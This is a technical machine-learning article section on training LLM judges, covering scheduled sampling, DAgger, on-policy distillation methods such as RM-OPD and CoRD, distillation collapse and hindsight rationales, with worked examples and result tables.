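Before training, they measured how much written reasoning would have helped, using a weighted error rate for ranking pairs of critiques. Qwen's error was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it, averaged over three attempts. For Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.065 and 0.050. Opus therefore gained more from reasoning, in both absolute and relative terms.

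Fine-tuning then closed about half of the gap between Qwen and Opus, averaged over five train-test splits, even though Opus reasoned in writing and Qwen did not. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes and to 0.053 after twelve, although the twelve-pass run trained on only 262 critiques. That improvement is several times what the original Qwen gained from reasoning.

Much of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, experts had rated 58 AI-written critiques at 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model rated 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, while the trained model rated none that high. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the judge had not simply memorised particular phrases. Retraining the judge on its own reasoning might have lowered the error further, but the researchers did not train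 a version that writes rationales.

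## Mixing reference and own text during training: scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling moves a judge gradually from reference rationales to its own within a single training run, whereas retraining switches all at once between two stages. Bengio and colleagues designed the method in 2015 for tasks such as image captioning and speech recognition, and their version mixes individual reference tokens with the model's own. Training for a judge could mix whole rationales instead, which avoids the main theoretical objection to the method. But no controlled test of scheduled mixing on a judge appears to exist, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

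### The algorithm

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it. Scheduled sampling flips a coin for each of those earlier tokens. With probability $\beta$ the model sees the reference token $y_t$, and otherwise it sees a token $\hat y_t$ that it sampled itself. The loss still rewards the model for predicting the reference token:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}), \qquad \tilde y_t = \begin{cases} y_t & \text{with probability } \beta \\ \hat y_t & \text{with probability } 1-\beta \end{cases}$$

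Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary teacher forcing, and setting $\beta = 0$ trains the model under the same conditions in which it is used. An untrained model's own tokens are close to random, so $\beta$ starts higher and falls as the model improves. In one speech recognition run, $\beta$ fell linearly from 0.25 to 0 over ten passes through the data and then stayed at 0.

Scheduled sampling makes training more sequential. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the model cannot sample a token until it has the tokens before it, whereas teacher forcing lets a transformer process every position at once.

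On image captions, scheduled sampling raised CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. Training with $\beta = 0$ throughout lowered it to 49.7, and flipping one coin per caption rather than one per token did about as badly. Using random words instead of the model's own gave 90.9, so about half the improvement may have come just from disturbing the text.

The speech experiments are closer to a judge's situation. The model assigned each short slice of a recording to one of 180 categories, using the sound and the earlier slices' labels. The table shows the percentage of slices it got wrong.

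| $\beta$ during training | Error when it sees reference labels | Error when it sees its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| From 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| From 0.5 to 0 | 34.1 | 35.0 |
| From 0.25 to 0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always 0 | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The two columns of errors come from different sets of recordings, but that can't explain differences this large. A model that trained only on reference labels did best when it received them and worst when it had to use its own, much as in the swap test on judges. Because neighbouring slices usually share a label, Bengio and colleagues suggest that this model relied too much on earlier labels and too little on the sound. A scorer makes the same mistake when it relies on its rationale instead of the response.

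### Huszár's objection

In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) showed that a model which perfectly minimises the scheduled sampling loss does not reproduce the reference text, so more data cannot fix the problem.

Suppose a response is long-winded and short of evidence. Half of its reference critiques read "too long" and the other half "poorly sourced". In one training example the reference is "too long", but the model samples "poorly" as its first word. The loss then rewards the model for writing "long" after "poorly", even though "long" makes sense after "too" but not after "poorly".

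Write $P$ for the frequencies in the reference text, $a$ for the first word and $b$ for the second. Once the model has learned the right frequencies for the first word, the best it can do on the second is

$$p(b \mid a) = \beta\, P(b \mid a) + (1-\beta)\, P(b)$$

The term $P(b)$ does not depend on the first word. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model writes "long" after "poorly" a quarter of the time. At $\beta = 0$ it does so half the time, and "poorly long" and "too sourced" become as common as the real critiques. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards memorising which words tend to occur at each position and ignoring what it has already written. Such a model may recover well from mistakes, but only because they don't affect what it writes next.

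Scheduled sampling nevertheless helped in practice. Huszár guessed that Bengio and colleagues had stopped training before the flaw took full effect. Their results are roughly what we would expect if the objection is right. Training with $\beta = 0$ failed on captions, where each word has to fit the words before it. It did almost as well as the best schedule on speech, where the sound largely determines the label whatever the earlier labels were. The failure on captions could also be due to the near-random tokens that an untrained model produces.

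### Asking the expert again

DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm of Ross and colleagues, also mixes the expert's decisions with the learner's, but it avoids this flaw by getting a new label for every situation. In each round, the expert makes each decision with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner does. The expert then labels every situation that arose with the decision it would make there. The algorithm adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new learner on all of them.

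In the critique example, an expert who found "poorly" on the page would continue with "sourced". The target always fits the text, so a learner that reproduces the expert's choices exactly also minimises the loss. The schedule also matters less, because Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the average of $\beta$ over the rounds tend to zero. The version that often worked best let the expert act only in the first round.

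This method requires an expert who remains available throughout training. In the experiments, the expert was a person for a racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros. A fixed set of reference rationales can't provide answers to new questions, but a teacher model can, and on-policy distillation relies on this.

### Mixing whole rationales

Mixing the judge's own tokens into a reference critique can reverse its argument as well as produce odd phrases, because a single changed word can be enough. If the reference reads "The proof is correct until the last step" and the judge's own token replaces "correct" with "wrong", the rest of the reference supports a conclusion that the critique has already contradicted.

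Flipping one coin per rationale keeps each argument intact. With probability $\beta$ the judge trains on the reference rationale $r^*$, and otherwise it writes a complete rationale $\hat r$ and trains only the scorer on it. The average loss is

$$L = -\beta \log p(r^*, y^* \mid x) \;-\; (1-\beta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat r}\big[\log p(y^* \mid x, \hat r)\big]$$

A reference word never follows a word the judge wrote, so the judge never learns to write "long" after "poorly". The gold score $y^*$ is also still a valid target, because it rates the response, not the rationale.

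Training still pushes the scorer towards ignoring the judge's own text, as Huszár's analysis would predict. That is not an error here, because the rationale is useful only as intermediate reasoning and adds no evidence about the gold score.

Bengio and colleagues got poor results when they flipped one coin per caption, but those results may not count against this design. Their model had to predict reference words after a stretch of its own text, and the reference words often did not fit that text. A gold score is more like a label in the speech experiments.

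The worked example gives an idea of how many of the judge's own rationales the mixture needs. Suppose the scorer cannot distinguish reference rationales from the judge's own, so it must give both the same weight.

| Share of own rationales in training | Weight on rationale | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

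An equal mixture of reference rationales and the judge's own removes more than nine-tenths of the error due to misplaced trust, so the exact schedule may not matter much as long as it ends with a large share of the judge's own rationales. A scorer that can detect the teacher's style could learn a separate weight for each source, and training on reference rationales would then not harm how it uses the judge's own.

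A schedule has two possible advantages over the two-stage procedure. The judge keeps learning to write from reference rationales, and the scorer trains on rationales from the current judge rather than an earlier copy. But the judge has to generate text throughout training. Mixing whole rationales also does not reduce drift, because the judge still learns to write by teacher forcing.

### Reason2Decide: from label to rationale

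The closest published use of a schedule on whole units of text is *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025), which works in the opposite direction by training medical models to give a decision first and then explain it. In ordinary training, such a model learns to explain the correct label, but in use it has to explain its own prediction, which may be wrong. Exposure bias therefore affects the explanation but not the decision, which never depends on an explanation.

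Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to write the reference rationale from the input. In the second, it learns both to predict the label and to write the rationale when given a label. For the first 5% of training steps, the given label is always the gold one, while the weight on predicting the label rises from 0 to 0.7, with the rest on writing the rationale. The chance that the model is given its own prediction instead of the gold label then rises steadily, reaching 90% after 59% of the steps and staying there. Hasan and colleagues stopped at 90% so that wrong predictions would not dominate.

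They used three datasets:

- **Clinical triage:** about 171,000 training notes from nurses on a telephone health line in Alberta, each with one of 12 recommendations, from home care to the emergency department. For the main experiment, a language model that knew the recommendation wrote the rationales, so these are hindsight rationales.
- **PubMedQA:** 70,000 training questions about biomedical research, answered yes, no or maybe.
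- **BioASQ:** 1,209 yes-or-no biomedical questions for training and only 82 for testing.

The models were versions of T5, an older language model, with 77, 250 and 800 million parameters. The table compares three kinds of training by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. The middle score column shows the better of two versions of a method that trains labels and rationales as separate tasks.

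| Dataset | Parameters (millions) | Labels only | Separate tasks | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 77 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 55.9 |
| Triage | 250 | 57.1 | 54.5 | 59.9 |
| Triage | 800 | 56.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| PubMedQA | 77 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | 250 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| PubMedQA | 800 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| BioASQ | 77 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| BioASQ | 250 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
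| BioASQ | 800 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 66.6 |

Reason2Decide came first in seven of the nine comparisons. Qwen-3-32B, a far larger model without task-specific training, scored 28.0, 58.3 and 50.7 on the three datasets, below the largest Reason2Decide model each time. A medical model with 8 billion parameters had the best score on BioASQ, 79.1. The source of the rationales made little difference in a smaller experiment on 12% of the triage data, where Reason2Decide scored 50.1 with rationales from a language model, 50.8 with the nurses' own and 51.1 with tidied versions of the nurses' text.

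Hasan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time from the 250-million-parameter model to see what each one contributes. BLEU measures how closely the rationales' wording matches the references.

| Version | Triage F1 | Triage BLEU | BioASQ F1 | BioASQ BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.92 | 22.74 | 68.02 | 3.55 |
| No first stage | 58.25 | 19.95 | 65.99 | 3.32 |
| No scheduled sampling | 57.28 | 22.59 | 68.06 | 3.07 |
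| No warm-up | 59.51 | 22.64 | 61.27 | 3.71 |

Without the second stage, F1 was zero, because the model had never learned to predict labels.

The schedule is meant to improve the rationales, but on triage it barely changed them. Its largest effect was on the labels, where F1 rose by 2.6 points. The model predicts the label before it sees any rationale, so the schedule can affect it only through the parameters that the two tasks share. Hasan and colleagues suggest that realistic training conditions help more on harder tasks. Chance may also have contributed, since one baseline of the same size had a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs.

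Huszár's problem also arises in this design. Suppose the correct label for a note is the emergency department, but the model predicts home care. The model then receives "home care" as its label, while the loss still rewards it for writing the reference rationale, which supports emergency treatment. It learns to disregard the label it is supposed to explain. Shen and colleagues cite the method as an example of training a model to recover from its errors. The rationale may return to the right answer, but it then contradicts the decision the user sees. Asking a teacher to explain the predicted label would remove the contradiction, but would train the model to defend wrong decisions.

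However, Reason2Decide scored higher when another language model rated how well each triage rationale justified the prediction. It averaged between 4.26 and 4.43 out of 5, against 4.02 to 4.19 for the better of the two versions with separate tasks. But those versions write their rationales without seeing a label, so supplying one could explain the difference. The test without scheduled sampling did not include this rating.

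### The missing experiment on judges

The closest design to scheduled sampling in an actual judge is Ghari and colleagues' system, whose rating component trains first on the teacher's explanations and then on the judge's own. The training switches completely from one to the other instead of mixing them gradually. Their main comparisons vary how the explainer is trained, so they do not isolate the effect of the switch.

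A controlled test would train three judges from the same seed model, with the same loss and number of updates. One would train on reference rationales, one on its own rationales, and one on a scheduled mixture of the two. All three would then score from rationales they wrote themselves. If the worked example is a good guide, the judge trained on the mixture should perform about as well as the one trained only on its own rationales, and it could perform better if the reference rationales improve its writing.

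Training on a model's own output does not always help. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that finds passages in a long document over several steps, each depending on the passages found so far. Training the system on its own earlier choices, which were sometimes wrong, gave about the same accuracy as teacher forcing on documents of the training length, but accuracy fell faster on longer ones. The correct passage was usually easy to tell apart from the others, so a small error in an earlier step rarely changed the next choice. When exposure bias is this mild, training on a model's own text may add more noise than useful practice.

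### Splicing teacher and student text

Recent methods for training smaller models on a teacher's output have returned to mixing tokens, but they choose where to mix by a rule rather than at random. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the student proposes each token and the teacher replaces those to which it assigns low probability. *AdaSwitch* (2025) switches to the teacher when the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, which adapts as the text goes on. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) uses a similar rule with a fixed threshold, so the teacher writes only the tokens on which the two strongly disagree. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) leaves the student's text intact and attaches short continuations by the teacher at selected points. Longer continuations give a steadier training signal but move further from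 what the student would write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRD*, derived the rate of replacement from the disagreement itself. Their sampler aims for a compromise between the student's probabilities $p_S$ and the teacher's $p_T$:

$$q(v) \propto p_S(v)^{1-\alpha}\, p_T(v)^{\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.6. Suppose a critique has reached "The third line is", and the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.6 and "wrong" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The compromise is 0.34 for "correct" and 0.66 for "wrong". The sampler always keeps "wrong" if the student proposes it, but keeps "correct" only 56% of the time and otherwise replaces it with "wrong". It therefore changes the word 26% of the time, the lowest rate that can produce the compromise probabilities. As the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's, replacements become rarer without a schedule.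 In one run, they fell from 6.9% of tokens to 4.9%.

Huszár's objection does not apply to these mixtures, for the same reason it does not apply to DAgger. In CoRD, the teacher supplies new target probabilities at every position, given the text that actually precedes it, so the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher.

Chen and colleagues tested six student models with up to 4 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Students trained with CoRD solved on average 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points more problems than those trained with on-policy distillation, which uses the student's unaltered text. Chen and colleagues also measured, on text that leaned towards the teacher, how much of the initial gap between student and teacher closed during training. For one student, CoRD closed 44.4% of the gap, on-policy distillation 37.4%, and placing a similar number of teacher tokens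 at random 39.1%. For a larger student, CoRD closed 21.7%, on-policy distillation 15.0% and random placement 14.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from replacing tokens where the models disagreed rather than at random.

None of the tests of CoRD involved a judge. Splicing in a teacher's corrections could help a judge write better critiques, because it fixes a mistaken word before the argument builds on it. But it would not be safe to train the scorer on these corrected critiques. They are more accurate than the ones the judge writes alone, so the scorer may again learn to trust the judge's critiques too much.

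## Having the teacher correct the student's own critiques: on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the judge writes a whole critique itself, and a teacher model then corrects it at every token. If the judge has written that the third line of a correct proof divides by zero, the teacher can read that sentence and give its own probabilities for the next token. Several leading developers use the method to train general-purpose language models. Su, Pan and colleagues describe what they believe is its first systematic use for judges in *RM-OPD* (2026). Their judge clearly outperformed one trained by reinforcement learning, but the experiment does not measure how much exposure bias the method removes.

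### One round of training

The judge in training is the student, and the teacher's parameters stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes a critique and a verdict for an input $x$.
2. The teacher reads this text in a single pass and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. It writes nothing.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position.
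4. An update to the student's parameters reduces the loss, and the updated student writes the next batch.

Let $\hat r$ be the student's text, including the verdict, and let $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$ after the same preceding text $\hat r_{<t}$. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over positions:

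$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\hat r \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t D(p_S \,\|\, p_T)\Big], \qquad D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The loss is zero when the student and teacher agree at every position the student reaches. As in DAgger, each target depends on what the learner has done so far.

A cheaper version needs the teacher's probability only for the token $\hat r_t$ that the student wrote:

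$$a_t = \log p_T(\hat r_t) - \log p_S(\hat r_t)$$

Training makes that token more likely if $a_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The average of $-a_t$ over the tokens the student might write is the reverse KL divergence. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that on mathematics problems this version did about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. The only clearly worse version compared just the single most likely token.

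### Reverse and forward KL

Forward KL swaps the two models:

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Fine-tuning on a large sample of the teacher's text minimises the average forward KL over that text. On-policy distillation with reverse KL therefore changes both which model writes the text and the direction of the divergence. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats these as separate choices, since a developer can use either divergence on either model's text.

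The direction matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. Suppose a critique of a flawed proof has reached "The third line is", and there are only three possible next words.

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wrong" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| "unjustified" | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| "correct" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL from the teacher | | 0.42 | 0.56 |
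| Forward KL from the teacher | | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Suppose "wrong" and "unjustified" are both good choices under the teacher's distribution. Student A nearly always writes "wrong" and almost never "unjustified". Student B still writes both, but it writes "correct" 40% of the time, compared with 5% for the teacher. Reverse KL favours A because it weights each word by how often the student writes it, whereas forward KL uses the teacher's frequencies as weights and favours B.

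If student B trains on reverse KL, $a_t$ is +0.51 when it writes "wrong", +0.41 when it writes "unjustified" and −2.08 when it writes "correct". One gradient step of size 1 on the logits lowers the probability of "correct" from 0.40 to 0.21 and raises "wrong" to 0.40 and "unjustified" to 0.39.

Reverse KL suits a judge that writes one critique per response, because the critique needs one sound line of argument, not every argument the teacher might have made. A judge that averages over many critiques may benefit more from variety. The better choice can also depend on what training comes next. Song and Zheng describe *RL Starts before RL*, a study in which students trained with reverse KL did better right after distillation, but those trained with forward KL did better on 14 of 20 tasks after reinforcement learning.

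### The verdict after a mistaken critique

The verdict is part of the student's text, so the teacher supplies probabilities for it too. The student thus learns to reach a verdict from its own critique, but its target is the verdict the teacher would give after reading that critique. Ankner et al. and Chiang et al. used the gold label as the target instead.

Suppose the student's critique praises a flawed proof. If the teacher detects the flaw, its verdict will contradict the praise, and the student will learn to discount such praise. But if the teacher relies on the critique, the student will learn to rely on it too. This is a real risk, because a teacher that learned to score from its own, more accurate critiques has not been trained to discount the student's. In the earlier worked example, a student that copied the mismatched scorer's verdicts would keep its error of 0.61, while training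 on gold scores would lower it to 0.25. A stronger teacher should do better than that scorer, because it also reads the response more accurately.

Song and Zheng cite evidence of this from questions about images. Only the teacher was given a close-up of the relevant part of the picture, but as it read more of the student's mistaken reasoning, its preference still shifted from the correct answer towards the student's wrong one. On-policy distillation may therefore correct drift in a judge's critiques without correcting misplaced trust. A developer could guard against this by training the critique on the teacher's probabilities and the verdict on the gold label. Su and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities for both.

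### Origins and comparisons with offline distillation

Two papers at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations established the method for language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues) lets the developer choose how much of the training text the student writes and which divergence measures the gap between student and teacher. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues) minimises reverse KL over whole responses, so the update for each token also takes into account the student's later disagreements with the teacher.

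Many later systems drop this last feature and treat the preceding text as fixed. That could matter when a judge starts with the wrong criterion, such as formatting. The teacher may disagree with the student only on later sentences, so training corrects those without discouraging the opening that led to them. Song and Zheng describe a constructed case in which token-by-token training gives an early decision no credit or blame, although all the later errors depend on it. Counting later disagreements toward the early decision fixes this but makes the training signal noisier.

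An experiment to isolate the benefit of removing exposure bias would keep the teacher, loss and amount of training the same and change only whether the student or the teacher writes the text. Some of the studies in Song and Zheng's survey come close to this, and most of them favour the student's own text. In *RL Starts before RL*, students distilled on their own text did better after reinforcement learning than students distilled on the teacher's text, with either direction of KL. Another method trains a model to follow instructions that it will no longer see in use, and its on-policy version beat its offline version in most tests. But the survey also describes two methods that tailor a fixed set of training text to the student in advance, and in some settings both beat the on-policy method tested against them.

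Offline and on-policy training can also be combined. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 responses from a 4-billion-parameter teacher, then continued with on-policy distillation. This student stayed ahead of one trained only with on-policy distillation. It had also been trained on far more of the teacher's output, so some of its lead may have come from the extra data. Still, the result suggests that training on reference rationales first can be useful, because it brings the student close enough to the teacher for the later corrections to help.

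None of these comparisons trained a judge.

### RM-OPD: three specialists and one student

Su and colleagues wanted a single judge that could compare pairs of responses in mathematics, code and safety. The usual approach is to use reinforcement learning on data from all three, rewarding the judge for correct verdicts. In their experiments, the domains interfered with one another. Adding safety data to a mixture of mathematics and code lowered accuracy on mathematics from 84.71% to 81.76%.

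They first trained three specialist judges by reinforcement learning, one per domain. The specialists then taught a new student that started from the same base model. The training data contained 74,086 pairs of responses, split almost equally among the domains. For each pair, the student wrote eight critiques with verdicts, and the specialist for that domain supplied the probability of each token. The loss was the version of reverse KL that takes less compute, with $a_t$ limited to between −10 and 10. The student received no reward for correct verdicts, so the gold labels affected it only through the specialists.

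The method has three further parts:

- **Routing:** a label attached to each training example determines which specialist corrects the student. The student never sees this label and has to work out for itself what kind of evaluation a pair requires.
- **Reweighting by domain:** critiques of mathematics were the longest and made up 63.28% of the tokens, against 21.96% for code and 14.76% for safety. Without an adjustment, mathematics would dominate the loss. Su and colleagues multiply each domain's loss by its target share divided by its actual share. With a target of one third each, those figures give weights of about 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety.
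- **Teacher-side criteria:** the specialists read written instructions that the student does not see. The mathematics specialist's instructions are to solve the problem before comparing the responses. The code specialist's are to trace both programs on the given examples and on edge cases, and the safety specialist's are to treat refusing a harmless request as a failure. The student learns to write as if it had read the criteria, and the same design works with a teacher that sees a human's rationale.

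The main analysis used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the base model and 12 benchmark subsets, four per domain. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.70 | 62.93 | 59.91 | 65.51 |
| Specialists, each in its own domain | 86.91 | 74.05 | 76.38 | 79.11 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 81.76 | 71.75 | 75.15 | 76.22 |
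| RM-OPD | 86.02 | 73.85 | 78.60 | 79.49 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.11 | 70.42 | 76.13 | 77.55 |

The student beat mixed reinforcement learning in every domain, by 3.27 points on average. Over a wider set of 16 subsets, the lead was 3.34 points with this base model and 3.96 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Su and colleagues also emphasise that the student surpassed its specialist teachers, but this result is fragile. The student's lead comes from safety, and almost all of the safety lead comes from one subset, RewardBench 2, where the student scored 70.22% and the specialists 62.44%. On the 11 subsets outside safety, the specialists were ahead by about 0.3 points on average. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, the student scored 75.41% over all 16 subsets, two points below its specialists.

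Removing the reweighting lowered the average score by 1.94 points and left mathematics almost unchanged. About 70% of the loss in code came from JudgeBench, which has only 73 code examples, so the drop of 9.59 points there amounts to seven examples. Removing the teacher-side criteria lowered the average score by 1.70 points, with the largest loss in safety. The criteria also lengthened the average critique from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effect of better criteria from that of longer reasoning.

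One of their examples compares two programs that should multiply the odd digits of a number and return 0 if there are none. The second program returns 0 whenever the product is 1, so it fails on the number 1. The judge trained with mixed reinforcement learning called both programs correct and preferred the second because it was shorter. The distilled judge traced the first example in the task and found the bug. It then wrongly claimed that the faulty program handles 11 correctly, but still chose the right program. Su and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often either judge behaves this way.

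### What the gain over reinforcement learning proves

RM-OPD's advantage over mixed reinforcement learning cannot come from removing exposure bias, because both judges trained on critiques they wrote themselves. The relevant control would be a student fine-tuned on critiques the same specialists wrote. Su and colleagues did not train one, and they state in their appendix that they used no offline text from the teachers.

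The gain must come from other differences between the two methods. The distilled student received a correction at every token, while the other judge received a single reward for each critique. The student also learned from specialists that had each trained on one domain, and only its teachers had the written criteria. Without the criteria, the student's average would be 77.79%, which would halve its lead over mixed reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues do not report how accurate the specialists are when they read the criteria, so the student may not have surpassed the teachers it actually learned from.

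A smaller experiment removed the interference between domains by training only on mathematics data. Reinforcement learning reached 83.87% on mathematics, and distillation from the mathematics specialist reached 84.10%. This suggests that corrections at every token add little by themselves, and that most of the benefit comes from combining several domains.

In the same experiment, the mathematics specialist and the judge both trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, yet the specialist scored 86.91% and the judge 83.87%. Su and colleagues do not explain this three-point gap. The two runs may have differed in length or settings, but the gap could also be due to chance, and it is nearly as large as RM-OPD's main gain.

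A direct test of exposure bias would train two students with the same specialists, criteria, reweighting and number of updates. One would train on critiques it writes itself and the other on critiques the specialists write, with the specialists' probabilities as targets for both. Each student would then score from a specialist's critique instead of its own, as in Chiang and colleagues' swap test with GPT-4's critiques, to measure how much its accuracy depends on who wrote the critique.

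### Which teachers can help

A more accurate teacher is not always a better one. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems with two different teachers. The first had started out identical to the student and then improved through reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second, a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's own family, was slightly more accurate than the first, but the student learned nothing from it.

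They then reversed the roles, using the improved small model as the student and its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Distillation from the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the student, had the same effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the student copies the teacher's way of reasoning, which can make the student worse even if the teacher scores higher. They recommend a teacher that reasons similarly to the student but has learned something new. RM-OPD's specialists fit this description, since each is the student's base model after further training.

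The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out commercial models that return only text. A developer with GPT-4's rationales from the Feedback Collection can fine-tune on them but cannot have GPT-4 correct a judge in this way. The standard form also requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If the teacher treats "unjustified" as one token and the student splits it into three, their token probabilities cannot be compared directly.

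Song and Zheng review several ways around these restrictions. Some methods match probabilities over stretches of text that both models can represent, but broader matching can be less exact. In one analysis, adding scores for longer stretches worsened results for all three pairs of models tested. Other methods need only text from the teacher and use that text to score the student's whole response, so the student no longer gets a correction at each token.

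### Reliability on text the teacher would not write

On-policy distillation gives the teacher text that it might never produce itself, including the student's mistakes. Li and colleagues took the student's mathematics solutions that were longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Some decline is unavoidable, because a nearly finished solution leaves little to correct. But the decline also means that the teacher's feedback is much less useful late in a long text.

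Training was therefore sensitive to response length. Li and colleagues got the best results when they limited responses to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, performance levelled off or fell, and training became unstable. In the run with the longest limit, the student's predictions became erratic first at the end of its responses, then progressively earlier.

RM-OPD's critiques average about 4,400 tokens, which is within the range that worked. The judge gives its verdict at the end, though, where the teacher is least reliable. Stopping generation early saves time when training models on other tasks, but here it would remove the verdict from training.

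One remedy is to train the teacher to continue from the student's text. Song and Zheng describe one method that does this once, before distillation, and another that repeats it as the student changes. Comparisons support both. For a judge, this training could use gold labels, so that the teacher learns how far to trust the student's critiques before the student learns from the teacher's verdicts.

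### Collapse

Training can also reward text that the teacher would never write. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, using a 4-billion-parameter teacher and an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student. The figures are percentages of responses to competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
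|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Student before distillation | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Student after distillation | 5.4 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

The loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so a developer watching only the loss would have noticed nothing wrong. Cui and colleagues compare the teacher to a reward model because it scores whatever the student writes. Before training began, they ranked the student's responses by the average of $a_t$. The responses the teacher scored highest were mostly wrong, and longer and more repetitive than the rest. Training then made such responses more common.

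A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a sentence has appeared several times, almost any language model gives it a high probability of appearing again, so the teacher's and student's probabilities are similar and $a_t$ is close to zero. In ordinary text, where their probabilities differ, $a_t$ is negative on average. Training therefore discourages repetitive text the least, even though the teacher would not have started repeating itself. *MiniLLM* reported a version of this problem in 2024. Without some text from the teacher in the mixture and an adjustment for length, its student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless responses while the reverse KL kept falling.

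Cui and colleagues tested two remedies. First, they ignored every response that reached the length limit. This raised average accuracy over four mathematics tests from 10.16% to 13.24%, although only about a tenth of the responses still counted towards training. With two larger teachers, the gains were 0.51 and 2.58 points. Second, they fine-tuned the student on the teacher's text beforehand, which prevented the collapse and led to an accuracy of 16.38%. The fine-tuned student was also stronger to begin with, so not all of the improvement comes from avoiding the collapse.

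With a well-matched teacher, a student with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 20.9% to 37.1%, but the trained student solved no problem that the original could not also solve in up to 1,024 attempts. The comparison was one-sided, since only the original student received extra attempts, and all the experiments used small models on mathematics. If judges behave the same way, on-policy distillation will make a judge perform its existing checks more reliably but will not teach it new ones. Reference rationales could, because they include the teacher's checks even when the student would not have made them.

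A judge's developer can check for the warning signs before training, because every input has a gold label. The developer has the untrained judge write several critiques for each input, then ranks them by the teacher's average $a_t$. If the top-ranked critiques reach the correct verdict more often than the others, training on the teacher's scores is probably safe. If they are mainly the longest or most repetitive, the judge needs either a different teacher or fine-tuning on reference rationales first.

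## Reference rationales written by someone who knew the answer

The writer of a hindsight rationale, such as GPT-4 in the Feedback Collection, already had the gold score or the correct answer. A judge that imitates the rationale lacks this information, as well as the writer's ability and style. Practice doesn't close the information gap, because nobody gives the judge the score when it is in use. Developers can avoid direct imitation by showing the rationale only to the teacher, or by turning it into criteria for grading the judge's own rationales.

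### Conclusions without a derivation

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. A response adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and answers 83. An author who doesn't have the answer has to work out that the response counted the 16 multiples of 6 twice and that the correct total is 67. An author who has the answer can write "The correct total is 67, so 83 is wrong" without finding the mistake.

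The shorter rationale is true and would pass a filter that keeps only rationales with the right verdict. But a judge that learns to write this way learns to state a total without counting. On a new problem, it may state a wrong total just as firmly and reject a correct response.

In symbols, the author writes from $p_T(r \mid x, y^*)$, but the judge sees only $x$. The best it can do by imitation is to average over the scores the author might have had in view:

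$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, p_T(r \mid x, y)$$

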